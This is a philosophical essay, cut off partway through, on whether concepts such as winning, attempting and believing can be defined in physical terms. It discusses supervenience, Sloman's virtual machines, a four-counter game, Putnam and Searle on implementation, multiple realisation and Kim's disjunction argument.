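# Can winning, attempting and meaning be defined in physical terms?

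## What it would take to define an intentional concept in physical terms

An intentional concept applies to something because that thing is directed at a goal, an object or a content. Attempting, believing and meaning are standard examples, as when an animal attempts to get out of a cage, a person believes that it will rain, or a word means something. Philosophers disagree about whether such concepts can be defined, even in principle, using only the terms of physics, chemistry and mathematics. One reason to expect that they can is that animals, brains and printed words all consist of ordinary matter.

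The dispute took its modern form in the 1930s, when Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), later writers often credit them with a thesis about language, that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement. Most philosophers now use the word for a thesis about the world, that everything is physical or at least bears an important relation to the physical.

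An engineer could record the voltage at every point in a chess computer's circuits throughout a game, and the word "winning" would not appear in the record. Yet a spectator could correctly say that the machine is winning. The word may be missing only because nobody has defined it in terms of voltages, or because, as Aaron Sloman argues, nobody could. His slides *Supervenience, Implementation and Virtual Machines* (2007) list a chess program in play among "running virtual machines", active processes that hardware carries out but that have a description of their own.

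The absence of the word does not show which of these explanations is correct. David Lewis, a leading physicalist of the late twentieth century, compared the world to a picture made of dots on a grid. A list of the dots does not contain the word "symmetrical", but the word is easy to define from the list. A picture is symmetrical if every dot on one side of the midline has a matching dot at the same height and distance on the other. "Cluttered", another of Lewis's examples, is harder to define because nobody has fixed how many dots make a clutter. Still, whether a picture is cluttered depends only on the dots. So a property can depend entirely on the items in a list, whether defining it from the list is easy, difficult, or perhaps impossible.

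### Five claims that go by the name of reduction

The most demanding claim is that sentences about winning, attempting and meaning can be translated into physical terms. "This stone is denser than water" and "this stone has more mass per unit of volume than water" have the same meaning, as anyone who understands both can see. Translating "the machine is winning" would require a sentence about voltages that has the same meaning. A beginner at chess can understand "winning" without ever having heard of a volt, which is good evidence that no such sentence exists. In its general form, the claim is that for every mental term F there is a physical term G such that "x is F if and only if x is G" is true by virtue of meaning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no physicalist has held this without qualification since before J. J. C. Smart's work of 1959. Smart proposed to analyse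 mental expressions in "topic-neutral" terms, which are neither mental nor physical.

An explicit definition states, in other vocabulary, the necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept to apply. It need not preserve meaning. For a perfect sphere, "this ball has a surface of 4π square centimetres" is true exactly when "this ball has a volume of 4π/3 cubic centimetres" is true, because both require a radius of one centimetre, but a child could understand one and still have to work out the other. The conditions must also match the concept in all possible cases, not only actual ones. Every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, but having a heart can't be defined as having a kidney, because a creature could have one without the other.

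A posteriori identity is identity that people discover by investigation rather than by analysing meanings. "The glass contains water" and "the glass contains H2O" report the same fact, though people spoke of water for millennia before any chemist could have said so. This relation is hard to rank by strength against explicit definition. If water is H2O, then being H2O is a condition that all and only water meets, which looks very like an explicit definition. But a property can be identical with a physical property even if nobody can write down the physical description. Identity can also hold between particular events without holding between kinds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the name "token physicalism" to the view that every event the special sciences deal with is a physical event. On that view, each episode of a machine's winning might be some electrical event, even if the episodes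 share no electrical feature that a definition could use.

Some philosophers doubt that a physicalist can settle for a posteriori identities. Let S be a complete physical description of the world and S* a complete description of everything in it. A physicalist holds that "if S, then S*" is necessarily true, and an a posteriori physicalist adds that nobody could know it by reasoning alone. Frank Jackson's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, assumes that necessary truths that can't be known by reasoning alone always follow from some contingent truth, S#, that we learn from experience. In that case "if S and S#, then S*" is knowable by reasoning alone. But if physicalism is true, S already includes S#, so "if S, then S*" is knowable by reasoning alone too. A physicalist can reply that not all such necessary truths have a contingent source, but that reply is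 controversial. Even if Jackson is right, an ideal reasoner who could work out from the entire physical state of the world that this machine is winning might still have no general definition of winning.

Realisation is a weaker relation than identity of kinds. "This memory cell holds a 1" may be true because "this capacitor is charged" is true, while in another machine a magnetised patch of disk holds the 1. Holding a 1 is therefore a different property from being charged. On Andrew Melnyk's account, the higher-level property is that of having some property with a certain causal role, and the physical property plays that role. Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker say instead that the causal powers of the higher-level property are a subset of those of the physical one. Both accounts allow multiple realisation, in which the same higher-level state occurs in physically different systems. This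 is the usual reason for accepting realisation and rejecting identity of kinds. Institutions also give a reason to doubt identity of particulars. There seems to be no physical object that is identical to the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, yet it would be odd to conclude that the court is immaterial.

The weakest claim is supervenience, which holds that there can be no difference of one kind without a difference of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Because the pigment molecules lie in the same places on both canvases, any green swirl in the original must also appear in the copy. But only the copy is a forgery, because that depends on who painted it. Similarly, if winning depends on the rules, the opponent or the history of the game,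 then a record of the chess computer's voltages covers too little of the world. Failing to find "winning" in that record would not show that it is missing from a fuller one.

Donald Davidson brought supervenience into the philosophy of mind in 1970, and almost everyone accepts some form of it for mind and body. Even a Cartesian dualist can accept it, if the laws of nature tie mental differences to physical ones. Philosophers disagree about how strong the "can" is in "there can be no difference". Suppose that a physical duplicate of a conscious person, but without consciousness, would break a law of nature but is otherwise possible. Then the mental supervenes on the physical only through a law that might have been different, as a metal's electrical conductivity supervenes on its thermal conductivity. Strengthening the "can" does not turn supervenience into realisation. The set whose only member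 is Socrates exists in every possible world where Socrates does, but a set is very different from a man. Similarly, a "necessitation dualist" holds that the mind is distinct from the body but cannot vary independently of it. For this reason, according to *Supervenience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers who want to say that one thing holds *in virtue of* another now tend to speak of "grounding". Whether the strongest form of supervenience implies definability depends on which combinations of physical properties count as physical.

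### What belongs to the physical vocabulary

The physical vocabulary consists of the terms of physics, chemistry, logic and mathematics, along with any term that can be defined from them. This definition doesn't specify which physics it means. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel raised this problem, and Gyenis (2025) points out in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* that Hempel used it against the claim that the language of physics could serve for all of science. Later writers used it against the claim that everything is physical.

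Hempel's dilemma is a problem for definitions in physical terms, whether the terms come from present or future physics. Present physics is very probably incomplete, and physicists will revise it, so a definition that uses its terms may fail along with the theory that supplied them. Future physics is unknown, so if a definition may use its terms, nobody knows which terms are allowed. Physicists in the year 3000 might have to add irreducible mental entities to their theory. "Believing" would then be a physical term, and the reductionist would have succeeded only by relabelling a mental term as physical. Appealing to an *ideal* physics, meaning one that accounts for everything, is no better, because it makes "everything is physical" true by definition.

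Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, answers that present physics is good enough for this purpose. Physicists know the range of conditions in which their current theories work, mental processes lie well inside that range, and there is good evidence that future physics will have no bearing on mental processes. This seems right for brains and is hard to doubt for a chess computer, which engineers designed using those theories. But it leaves open what "physical" means in general. For example, medieval impetus theory is false, but impetus would have been a physical property if it had existed.

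Others define the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental. The standard objection is that *élan vital*, the life force that vitalists believed in, would have been neither mental nor physical. The proposal therefore fails as a general definition, but a physical definition of an intentional concept must still exclude mental terms. A definition of "believing" that contained "meaning" or "wanting" would be circular for this purpose, whatever physicists came to say about those words.

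Gyenis gives up the claim about language. On his proposal, each theory sorts regions of space and time by the observable content it assigns them. One theory supervenes on another if the other's sorting is at least as fine. He argues that present physics separates every pair of regions that psychology separates, and that later physics will sort at least as finely, so psychology will still supervene on physics when physics changes. If he is right, supervenience escapes the dilemma. But a finer sorting does not provide a formula that picks out the cases of believing, so a reductionist who wants explicit definitions still needs Bokulich's reply or something like it.

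Three words are especially troublesome because most proposed definitions use them. One is "cause", which rarely appears as a technical term in fundamental physics. In 1927 Bertrand Russell restricted physical vocabulary to logic and mathematics, but contemporary philosophers who partly follow him also allow talk of causes and laws. There is a fair case for allowing "cause" here, because it is topic-neutral in Smart's sense. Geologists talk about the causes of landslides, and using the word doesn't presuppose a mind.

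Whether "information" can be used in a physical definition depends on the sense of the word. Fred Dretske's sense is the most useful to a reductionist. On his definition, a device's being in state F carries information about a property G if, as a matter of natural law, the device would not be in F unless something had G. The height of mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature in this sense, and the definition mentions only states and laws. But people also speak of information that is false or that someone has misunderstood. Information in that sense has a content, which is what the reductionist set out to define. Anyone who uses the word in a definition therefore needs to say which sense they mean. *Why Physics Should Care About the Mind* contrasts the familiar description of the mind as an information-processing system with a description in the terms of physical theory.

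Part of the definition of "computation" uses no mental terms. A table that gives a machine's next state and output for each state and input is purely mathematical. But to claim that a particular piece of silicon carries out the table, we must also say which voltages count as which states. If they count only because a person reads them that way, the definition depends on a mind. Other definitions include an observer explicitly. According to edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Alan Turing's test amounts to a definition of intelligence that avoids having to specify intelligent behaviour in non-mental terms by using a human judge who tries to tell machine from person.

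A physical definition that may use mathematics can refer to patterns, sequences of states and functions from one set to another, which matters because no single quantity in the voltage record will deserve the name "winning". It can also assert that *there exist* states with certain properties without naming them. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes how Lewis used this device to define "pain". One writes down a theory of how pain arises from inputs, interacts with other mental states and leads to outputs, then replaces each mental term with a variable. The resulting definition contains no mental words, only the claim that there are states related in these ways. Whether it is true of the right creatures is a separate question, but the lack of a *word* for pain in physics is no objection to it.

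### Intentionality, intending and intensional sentences

The philosopher Franz Brentano named the problem in 1874, when he revived the medieval term "intentionality" for the mind's directedness toward objects. He held that every mental phenomenon has an object. To judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that this directedness puzzled him because its object need not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar unless he existed, but Ponce de Leon searched for the fountain of youth, which did not exist. A physical relation such as being heavier than something, or colliding with it, requires two things, while searching apparently requires only one.

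Intentionality is broader than intending. Intending to go home is one particular state of mind, which helps to bring about action. Beliefs, fears and hatreds are also directed at objects, but a person can have them without planning to do anything. Sentences on paper have meaning too, so anyone who defends Brentano's claim that only minds have intentionality must account for them. The usual answer is that their intentionality is derived, in that they mean something because people use them to express thoughts.

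A sentence is intensional, with an s, if replacing a term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether it is true. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so "Hesperus is shining" must be true if "Phosphorus is shining" is. But "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" can be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, because Ava may not know that the two names refer to the same planet. Reports of thought are often intensional, and Roderick Chisholm used such features as criteria for intentionality.

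Intentionality and intensionality can each occur without the other. It may be a law of nature that all Ps are Q and no law that all Ps are R, even if exactly the same things happen to be Q and R, so statements of law are intensional without being about any mind. Seeing is plausibly intentional, but some reports of it are not intensional. For example, anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, whether or not they knew that Gary was Ajar. So a reductionist who allows "law" into the physical vocabulary has already allowed intensional sentences, and the intensionality of belief reports is not enough to refute a proposed definition of believing.

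### The main positions

W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that no one can explain intentional terms in non-intentional ones. He thought this left two options. Either intentional talk is indispensable and physicalism is false, or physicalism is true and intentional talk has no scientific basis. These are the only options if physicalism requires translating or defining intentional terms in physical ones. A physicalist who accepts only realisation or supervenience does not have to choose between them.

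Reductionists hold that intentional concepts have physical definitions, or that intentional properties are identical with physical ones. Non-reductive physicalists reject both claims but hold that physical states realise every intentional state, or at least that no intentional difference is possible without a physical one. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland deny that there are any beliefs or desires to define. Dualists hold that mind and body are both real and that neither is a form of the other.

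The second of these positions has the least settled claim to be called physicalist. Crane, in *Dualism, Monism, Physicalism*, argues that a physicalist must either identify mental phenomena with physical ones or explain them in physical terms, and that someone who does neither would do better to claim a monism that is not physicalist. A defender of realisation can reply that showing how a physical state plays a mental role explains the mental in physical terms. That reply works only if the role can be described without the intentional words the description was meant to explain.

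## Winning: the chess program and the hardware that runs it

When a writer inserts a letter into a full line, a word processor moves the end of that line down to the next. The next line may then overflow too, and sometimes every later page changes. Sloman (2011), in *Evolution*, points out that no instrument for measuring the computer's physical properties would detect a word, a page or a spelling mistake in it. Yet the extra letter plainly caused the pages to change. He holds the same view of a chess program. A running program contains threats and defensive moves, and he claims that neither "threat" nor "defence" has a definition in the language of physics.

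### Sloman's argument

Sloman distinguishes three things that people call machines. A mathematical model is an abstract structure, like a number or a proof, and it can't do anything. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, is a mathematical model when it is the subject of a theorem. A physical machine consists of atoms, voltages and switches. A running virtual machine, such as a chess program in play, is active like a physical machine, but people describe it in terms of pawns and captures. The phrase "virtual machine" alone is ambiguous because it can also refer to a specification, which is a mathematical model, as "the Java virtual machine" usually does.

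Flight control shows why the difference between a model and a running machine matters. Mathematically, three computers running the same program are equivalent to one computer that simulates all three. But an engineer who wants a reliable aircraft installs three separate computers and has them vote, because a single fault could stop all three simulated computers at once. Reliability is a property of the running machines, and theorems about the model don't cover it.

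Sloman argued for the indefinability of such concepts in papers of 2010 and 2011. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The same chess virtual machine can run on physically different hardware, even for the same sequence of moves.
2. No fixed list of physical descriptions joined by "or" is equivalent to a description of the virtual machine, because the machine's specification decides which hardware is adequate.
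3. No description of physical inputs and outputs is equivalent to it either.
4. The running virtual machine has effects, including physical ones.
5. Therefore some things that really happen, such as threats in a running game, fall under concepts that nobody can define in the language of physics.

He supports the second premise by describing how programmers work. When they find a bug, they can correct the program's text without making a different correction for each kind of computer, because compilers translate the program into instructions for each processor. A list of suitable hardware drawn up today would also omit whatever engineers build next century, though it could run the same chess program.

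Inputs and outputs vary just as much. A player can enter a move by mouse, keyboard, microphone or email. Sloman adds that some virtual machines do far more than their outputs show, such as the visual system of a person watching turbulent rapids.

For the fourth premise, Sloman describes a chess program that detects a threat and therefore chooses a defensive move, which changes the contents of the memory and the picture on the screen. He thinks it is false to call the detection "epiphenomenal", meaning that it causes nothing, as some philosophers would, because engineers build virtual machines so that events in them make other things happen. He does not conclude that programs contain non-physical stuff that could survive without the hardware.

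The first three premises rule out definitions that name a single physical state, a fixed list of states, or a set of physical inputs and outputs, but they don't rule out a definition by structure. On such a definition, hardware runs a given machine if it has physical states that correspond to the machine's states and cause one another as the specification requires. This covers hardware not yet invented. If the specification determines which hardware is adequate, there must be some condition that all adequate hardware meets. The rules of chess are functions on arrangements of pieces over 64 squares, so for chess, at least, stating this condition seems to require only mathematical and causal terms.

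Sloman could reply that the specification contains words like "pawn" and "threat", which get their meaning mainly from their role in a theory of chess. He compares them to "gene" and "valence", which scientists can't define in terms of actions and observations. But valence is a concept of chemistry, so it is already part of the physical vocabulary and isn't an example of a concept outside it. Lewis's method also defines terms by their role in a theory, so words that get their meaning this way can still be defined.

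It is easy to begin defining "threat". A white bishop attacks a black knight if the rules would allow the bishop to move to the knight's square. In a stronger sense, White has a threat if White could force a win if Black had to pass, but not otherwise. "Defence" is harder to define because it has two senses. It can mean any move that removes a threat, which is as easy to define as the threat itself, or it can mean a move that a player makes *in order to* remove a threat. A beginner who blocks an attack without noticing it has defended only in the first sense. Sloman does not separate these senses, and he admits in a footnote that the indefinability of "threat" and "defence" needs more discussion than he has space for. His conclusion therefore rests on a claim that he states but doesn't argue for.

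Sloman also argues that because concepts such as winning can't be defined in physical terms, events in a virtual machine are not identical with physical events. This doesn't follow, because token physicalists accept such identities without definitions. His better argument is that the hardware implements the program but the program doesn't implement the hardware, whereas if they were identical, each would implement the other. A defender of identity can use Sloman's own distinctions to reply that perhaps only one process is running, and implementation relates that physical process to a specification, which is a mathematical model.

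### A game with four counters

Chess is too large to check by hand, but a much smaller game is enough to test whether "winning" can be defined. Ann and Ben have a heap of four counters. Starting with Ann, they take turns removing one or two counters until none are left, so there are only five possible sequences of moves.

| Counters removed, in order | Winner if taking the last counter wins | Winner if taking the last counter loses |
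|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ben | Ann |
| 1, 1, 2 | Ann | Ben |
| 1, 2, 1 | Ann | Ben |
| 2, 1, 1 | Ann | Ben |
| 2, 2 | Ben | Ann |

Suppose that taking the last counter wins. Ann can force a win by taking one. If Ben then takes one, she takes the remaining two, and if he takes two, she takes the one that is left. Now suppose that taking the last counter loses. Ann then loses against best play. If she takes one, Ben takes two, and if she takes two, Ben takes one. Either way, she has to take the last counter.

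"Has won" is easy to define once every complete play is labeled with a winner. Let L be a function that assigns a winner to each of the five plays. Then Ann has won if and only if the play is complete and L assigns Ann to it as the winner.

"Can force a win" takes one more step. Write W(p) for the player who can force a win from position p:

- If the game is over at p, then W(p) = L(p).
- If it is X's turn at p, then W(p) = X if some legal move leads to a position q with W(q) = X. Otherwise W(p) is X's opponent.

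The game lasts at most four moves, so these two clauses settle every position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* puts the idea in terms of strategies, which are functions that give a player a choice at each of their turns. A strategy is a winning one if the player who uses it always wins, whatever the opponent does. The players can't both have a winning strategy, because if they used them against each other, both would win. The same kind of definition applies to chess, with a third label for draws, although chess has so many positions that nobody has been able to work out the value of the opening one.

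A spectator who says that the machine is winning often means, more loosely, that it will probably beat this opponent. Suppose that Ben always takes one counter in the game where taking the last counter loses. Ann can take one, Ben takes one, and Ann takes one again, which leaves him with the last. She is winning against Ben from the start, though she would lose to a perfect player. A definition of this sense has to include how the players are disposed to move, but those dispositions are not obviously harder to describe physically than anything else about the players.

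All of these definitions take L as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition also starts from two sets of plays, one for each player's wins. The legal moves do not determine L, as one can prove with a method that the logician Alessandro Padoa described in 1900. To show that a term can't be defined from certain others, one finds two cases that agree on everything the other terms describe but differ on the term in question. The two versions of the counter game have the same heap, legal moves and five plays, but after 1, 2, 1 Ann has won under one and lost under the other. So no formula about the legal moves alone can define "has won".

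This does not prove that "has won" lacks a physical definition. Two real games with the same moves may still differ physically, for example in the rules printed on the box or in the players' brains. The obvious place to look for the missing labels is the players' behavior. From a heap of two, a program that plays perfectly will take both counters if taking the last one wins, but only one if taking the last one loses, so it is easy to tell from the move which rule the program is playing by.

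However, a program trying to *lose* the version in which taking the last counter wins will also take only one. At every size of heap, the best way to lose one version is the best way to win the other. An observer who knows whether the program is playing to win can work out from its moves which ending counts as a win, and vice versa, but the moves alone reveal neither. Inspecting the program's code may not help either. One programmer might give the value +1 to plays in which the program takes the last counter, and have it choose the move with the highest value. Another might give those plays −1 and have it choose the lowest. Both programs steer towards taking the last counter, despite the opposite signs.

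Sloman objects to definitions by input and output because programs that behave identically can also differ inside. In the game where taking the last counter wins, a program could look up each move in a table with four entries. A second program could divide the size of the heap by three and take the remainder, or take one counter if there is no remainder. A third could search through every way the game might continue. If all three take one counter from the losing heap of three, they make the same moves and win the same games. But only the program that searches ever has a state corresponding to "if I take two now, Ben can take the last two". Sloman accepts that a vast table could in principle reproduce all of a person's behaviour without the person's virtual machinery. The play and the labels alone therefore determine whether a program *has won*, but not whether it *has detected a threat*,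 which depends on how the program works.

### Playing to win

Michael Dummett made the point about labels in "Truth" (1959), where he compared being true with winning a game. A formal description of chess might give the opening position and the legal moves, and classify the final positions as wins for White, wins for Black or draws. Dummett observed that this omits part of the concept of winning, which is that players play to win. He imagined a variant in which each player tries to be checkmated. It would be a completely different game, but the same formal description would fit it. Every theorem about chess positions would hold for both games, though the players would be interested in different theorems.

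Dummett was mainly interested in truth. He thought that people aim to make true statements, and that an account of truth which only sorts sentences into true and false omits this. But his observation about games applies directly to the function L. If its values were "red" and "blue" instead of "Ann" and "Ben", all the calculations would work the same way. A red ending is a win for Ann only because she is supposed to aim for red endings.

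Winning endings are physically and mathematically diverse, and it would be hard to find anything they all have in common except their relation to the players' aims. A chess player wins by giving checkmate, a golfer by taking the fewest strokes, and a football team by scoring more goals. Queloz (2019) discusses philosophers who explain blame, knowledge and testimony by the point of these concepts, on the idea that a subject too varied to define sharply might still be unified by its point. This approach suits winning well.

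"Winning" seems hard to define in physical terms mostly because "attempting" is. As a first definition, an ending is a win for X if X aims to bring it about when playing the game. The other parts of the definition, such as positions, moves and forcing, are mathematical. If "aims" has a physical definition, then "winning" has one too. If it doesn't, the failure to define "winning" is not separate evidence against reductionism.

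This first definition is too simple, because people sometimes win without aiming to. A father who is trying to let his daughter win may take the last counter by mistake and win himself, and a program that picks its moves at random can also win. So whether a player has won can't depend on what that player wants. It depends on which game they are playing, which depends on an agreement, a rulebook or a custom. One could say that the players have agreed to treat a certain ending as the goal, whether or not they pursue it, but this still explains winning in terms of aims. Or one could say that the rules make it correct to call the father the winner, but then the reductionist must also find a physical definition of following a rule correctly.

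Either way, the difficulty has little to do with virtual machines. Ann and Ben could play with pebbles on a beach, with no software, and the legal moves would still not determine who had won. For "winning", the gap already exists between the moves of a game and the aims or rules of its players, though Sloman's examples make it look like a gap between a program and its hardware.

### Which program the hardware runs

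A definition of "the machine has won" must also state which physical states of the machine count as which positions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that with enough ingenuity almost any object can be matched to almost any program. If they are right, a stone plays the counter game as much as a computer does.

Putnam's argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988) concerns automata, which are sets of abstract states with rules for passing from one to another. He assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the outside influences on it constantly change. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns removing counters from a heap of four, with Ann going first. If they remove 1, 2 and 1, the heap goes from four to three to one to zero. Now consider a stone warming in the sun from 9:00 to 9:04, and suppose we call its physical states during the first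 minute "four", those during the second "three", those during the third "one" and those during the last "zero". The stone then goes through the states of the game in the right order, and the laws of physics carry it from each to the next. If taking the last counter wins, Ann has won. With a different choice of names, the stone goes from four to two to zero, and Ben has won. Putnam can also handle an automaton that returns to an earlier state, by counting the stone as being in that state during several separate periods.

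Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation depends on an observer who assigns the symbols, so physicists could not discover it in an object. This would be a serious problem for a reductionist, whose definitions can't depend on a mind. It would be equally serious for Sloman, because interpreting a wall as a word processor doesn't make the wall do anything, and a virtual machine that existed only in an interpretation could hardly change what is on a screen.

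David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the matching must also hold for what *would* have happened. With three counters left, a machine that plays the game would go to two if a player removed one, and to one if a player removed two. Putnam's matching covers only what the stone actually did between 9:00 and 9:04, so nothing about the stone corresponds to the move Ben didn't make.

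Chalmers also showed that this requirement is not enough on its own. Suppose the stone contains something that works as a clock and something like a dial that stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting gives a different series of physical states, and one can match each series to what a program would do from a different starting state. Claims about what would have happened are then true as well, at least for programs that take no input. Chalmers therefore required the matching to preserve the program's division into parts. In the counter game, one part records how many counters remain and another records whose turn it is. Each must correspond to a separate part of the hardware, and the next state of each must depend on the others as the program specifies. A stone is very unlikely to satisfy this for any but the simplest programs.

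This is a good answer to the claim that everything runs every program, and it uses only parts, causes and what would happen under other conditions. But it doesn't guarantee that each device runs only one program. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. Similarly, a device with a lamp that lights when Ann takes the last counter would work equally well for either version of the counter game. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could prevent his wall from running WordStar, but insisted that an observer would still have to assign the symbols. The circuit shows that he was partly right, though choosing between two readings that fit a circuit's causal structure is very different from reading whatever one likes into a wall.

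Gualtiero Piccinini adds in *Physical Computation* (2015) that a computing system must be a mechanism with the *function* of processing its internal states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. A stone or a wall has no such function. This requirement also explains how a machine can make a mistake. If running a program only required a machine's states to match the program's, a chess computer with a broken chip would be running some other program perfectly. On Piccinini's account, it is failing to perform its function.

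A reductionist now has to define "function". Piccinini understands functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, which include survival and whatever people want from their tools. The computation in an artefact like a chess computer therefore depends partly on people's goals. This isn't a problem for Piccinini, whose explanation of computation wasn't meant to do without goals. But his account can't help to define "attempting" unless someone can define the relevant goals independently.

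Sloman replies to Searle differently, arguing that observers don't supply the causation in a running virtual machine. A word processor may store text in pieces scattered around the memory, each including the address of the next. The text still has an order because the mechanisms that process it follow those addresses. They would do this with nobody watching, and an extra letter would still push words onto the next page.

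A program for the counter game would allow a direct test of this. Suppose taking the last counter wins, and the program is about to take one from a heap of three. If an engineer changes the stored number from three to two, the program will take two instead. If the engineer moves the number to another place in memory and updates the references to it, the program will still take one. So the move depends on the number stored, not on where it is. No one could do a comparable experiment on the stone, because renaming its state during the second minute would not change what it does.

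This reply is convincing against Searle, but it makes the indefinability claim harder to defend. If the causal organisation of the hardware determines which program is running, then a description of that organisation is a plausible candidate for a physical definition. Sloman says that even the people who designed the software couldn't tell that it was running by opening the computer and studying the patterns of physical activity. This may well be true, but such a description could still exist even if it would be hard to find.

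His best remaining point is that the matching between a program and its hardware keeps changing while the program runs, as the operating system moves things around in memory. A structural definition would have to allow for this, but it can't allow every change, because Putnam's trick with the stone also relies on a matching that changes from minute to minute. One way to tell the cases apart is to require the hardware itself to keep track of the changes. A computer stores a record of where each item has gone and uses it to find the item again, while the list that matches the stone's states to the positions of a game has no effect on the stone.

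## Functional role: whether dependence on physics brings definability

One chess program can run on different kinds of hardware. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and they have built a general argument on it against physical definitions of mental states. In 1967 Hilary Putnam considered the view that mental states such as pain are physical-chemical states of the brain. Anyone who holds this view, he argued, must specify a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when in pain, and that no possible creature has when it is not. He thought it very unlikely that such different brains share such a state. The view would be false if even one mental state, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

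This argument needs more than a difference in materials. Jaegwon Kim, later its best-known critic, pointed out that a wooden spoon and a glass rod can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Block accepts the point and makes the argument more precise with a vending machine that sells Cokes for ten cents and has two states. In state S1, a dime produces a Coke, and a nickel produces nothing but puts the machine into S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. Engineers could build the machine from gears, relays or transistors. Block can't think of a plausible physical property that all possible machines in S2 share, apart from playing this role.

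Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to sciences such as economics. His example is Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A classical reduction would need "bridge laws" that match each economic kind in Gresham's law with a physical kind, and a law of physics that connects those physical kinds. Fodor concedes that if every exchange is a physical event, some physical predicate applies to all the exchanges that ever happen and to nothing else. An immortal physicist could compile this predicate at the end of history. But it would be "wildly disjunctive" and would leave out exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

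Fodor also denies that joining physical kinds with "or" gives a kind that can appear in a law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants synthesise carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. He does not think it is a law that sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that a derivation can still explain a law even if it contains a great many "or"s. This seems right, since mathematicians often prove a theorem by dividing it into cases. But even if Fodor is right about laws, it doesn't follow that "monetary exchange" has no physical definition. A definition only has to match the concept in all possible cases, and a disjunction might do that. (Donald Davidson denied for quite different reasons, to do with belief, that there are strict laws connecting the mental and the physical.)

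### Joining all the physical cases with "or"

Kim replied that if mental properties supervene on physical ones, a suitable disjunction must exist. Leuenberger (2018) gives a generalised version of Kim's proof in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*. The proof assumes that any two possible individuals with the same physical properties, including relations to their surroundings, also have the same beliefs. If someone believes that it will rain, her complete physical profile lists every physical property she has and denies every one she lacks. Anyone else who fits that profile must also believe that it will rain. Joining the profiles of all possible people who believe this with "or" gives the required disjunction.

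Everyone with the belief satisfies this disjunction, because it includes their own profile, and anyone who satisfies it shares a profile with a believer and so has the belief too. The disjunction therefore covers merely possible cases, which Fodor's list left out. So Sloman's claim that no fixed list of physical descriptions is equivalent to a virtual machine is true only of lists that someone could draw up.

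Lewis's dot pictures show how long such disjunctions can be. A ten-by-ten grid of points allows 2^100 pictures, and in 2^50 of them the right half mirrors the left. Kim's method defines "symmetrical" by a disjunction of 2^50 profiles, which would take more than 35 years to write out at a million profiles a second. But "symmetrical" can also be defined in one sentence, so the length of a disjunction is no evidence against there being a short definition too.

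Supervenience is also no evidence that a readable definition exists. There are 2^(2^100) ways to sort the pictures into two groups, far more than there are definitions short enough for anyone to read. Most of these sortings therefore have no readable definition, though every one supervenes on the dots. We can't tell from supervenience alone whether "believing" is more like "symmetrical" or more like one of these arbitrary sortings.

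An explicit definition has to state its conditions, and if there are infinitely many profiles, nobody could state their disjunction even in principle. Lewis thought that if supervenience holds, some correct scheme of translation must exist, but he left open whether any such scheme is "less than infinitely complex". Nor could anyone choose which profiles to include without already knowing which ones belong to believers. Kim's proof is better evidence for an identity of properties than for a definition. If properties are identical whenever they coincide in all possible cases, and if a disjunction of physical properties is itself physical, then believing is a physical property, whether or not anyone can define it.

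Even an infinitely long sentence may not be enough to define a mental property in physical terms. Many philosophers claim only that mental properties supervene *globally*, meaning that two entire possible worlds that are physically alike must also be mentally alike. Frank Jackson and Robert Stalnaker argued that Kim's result still follows if the profiles include relations to the rest of the world. Leuenberger objects that this works only if the profiles form a set. He compares the problem to saying there are as many knives as forks on a table, in a language that can't refer to sets. One can say "one of each, or two of each, or three of each", and so on for ever, if the language is infinitary. But if there is no limit to the size of possible worlds, some cases of global supervenience would need a disjunct for every size of infinity, and there are too many of these to form a set.

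Leuenberger grants that a property escapes this objection if it occurs only in worlds with our laws of nature and those laws limit the size of the world. He doubts that mental properties are like this. However, a reductionist can avoid his counterexample by defining believing only for creatures that our physics allows.

### When a finite definition must exist

The logician Evert Willem Beth proved in 1953 that, in one important case, a finite definition is always available. The case concerns first-order logic, in which one can generalise about objects but not about sets or properties of objects. Let T be a first-order theory that contains a predicate P and some other terms. A model of T is a structure in which every sentence of T is true. Suppose that any two models with the same objects and the same interpretation of the other terms also agree about which objects are P. Then there is a finite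 formula φ, containing only the other terms, such that T implies

∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)),

which means that for every x, x is P if and only if φ is true of x.

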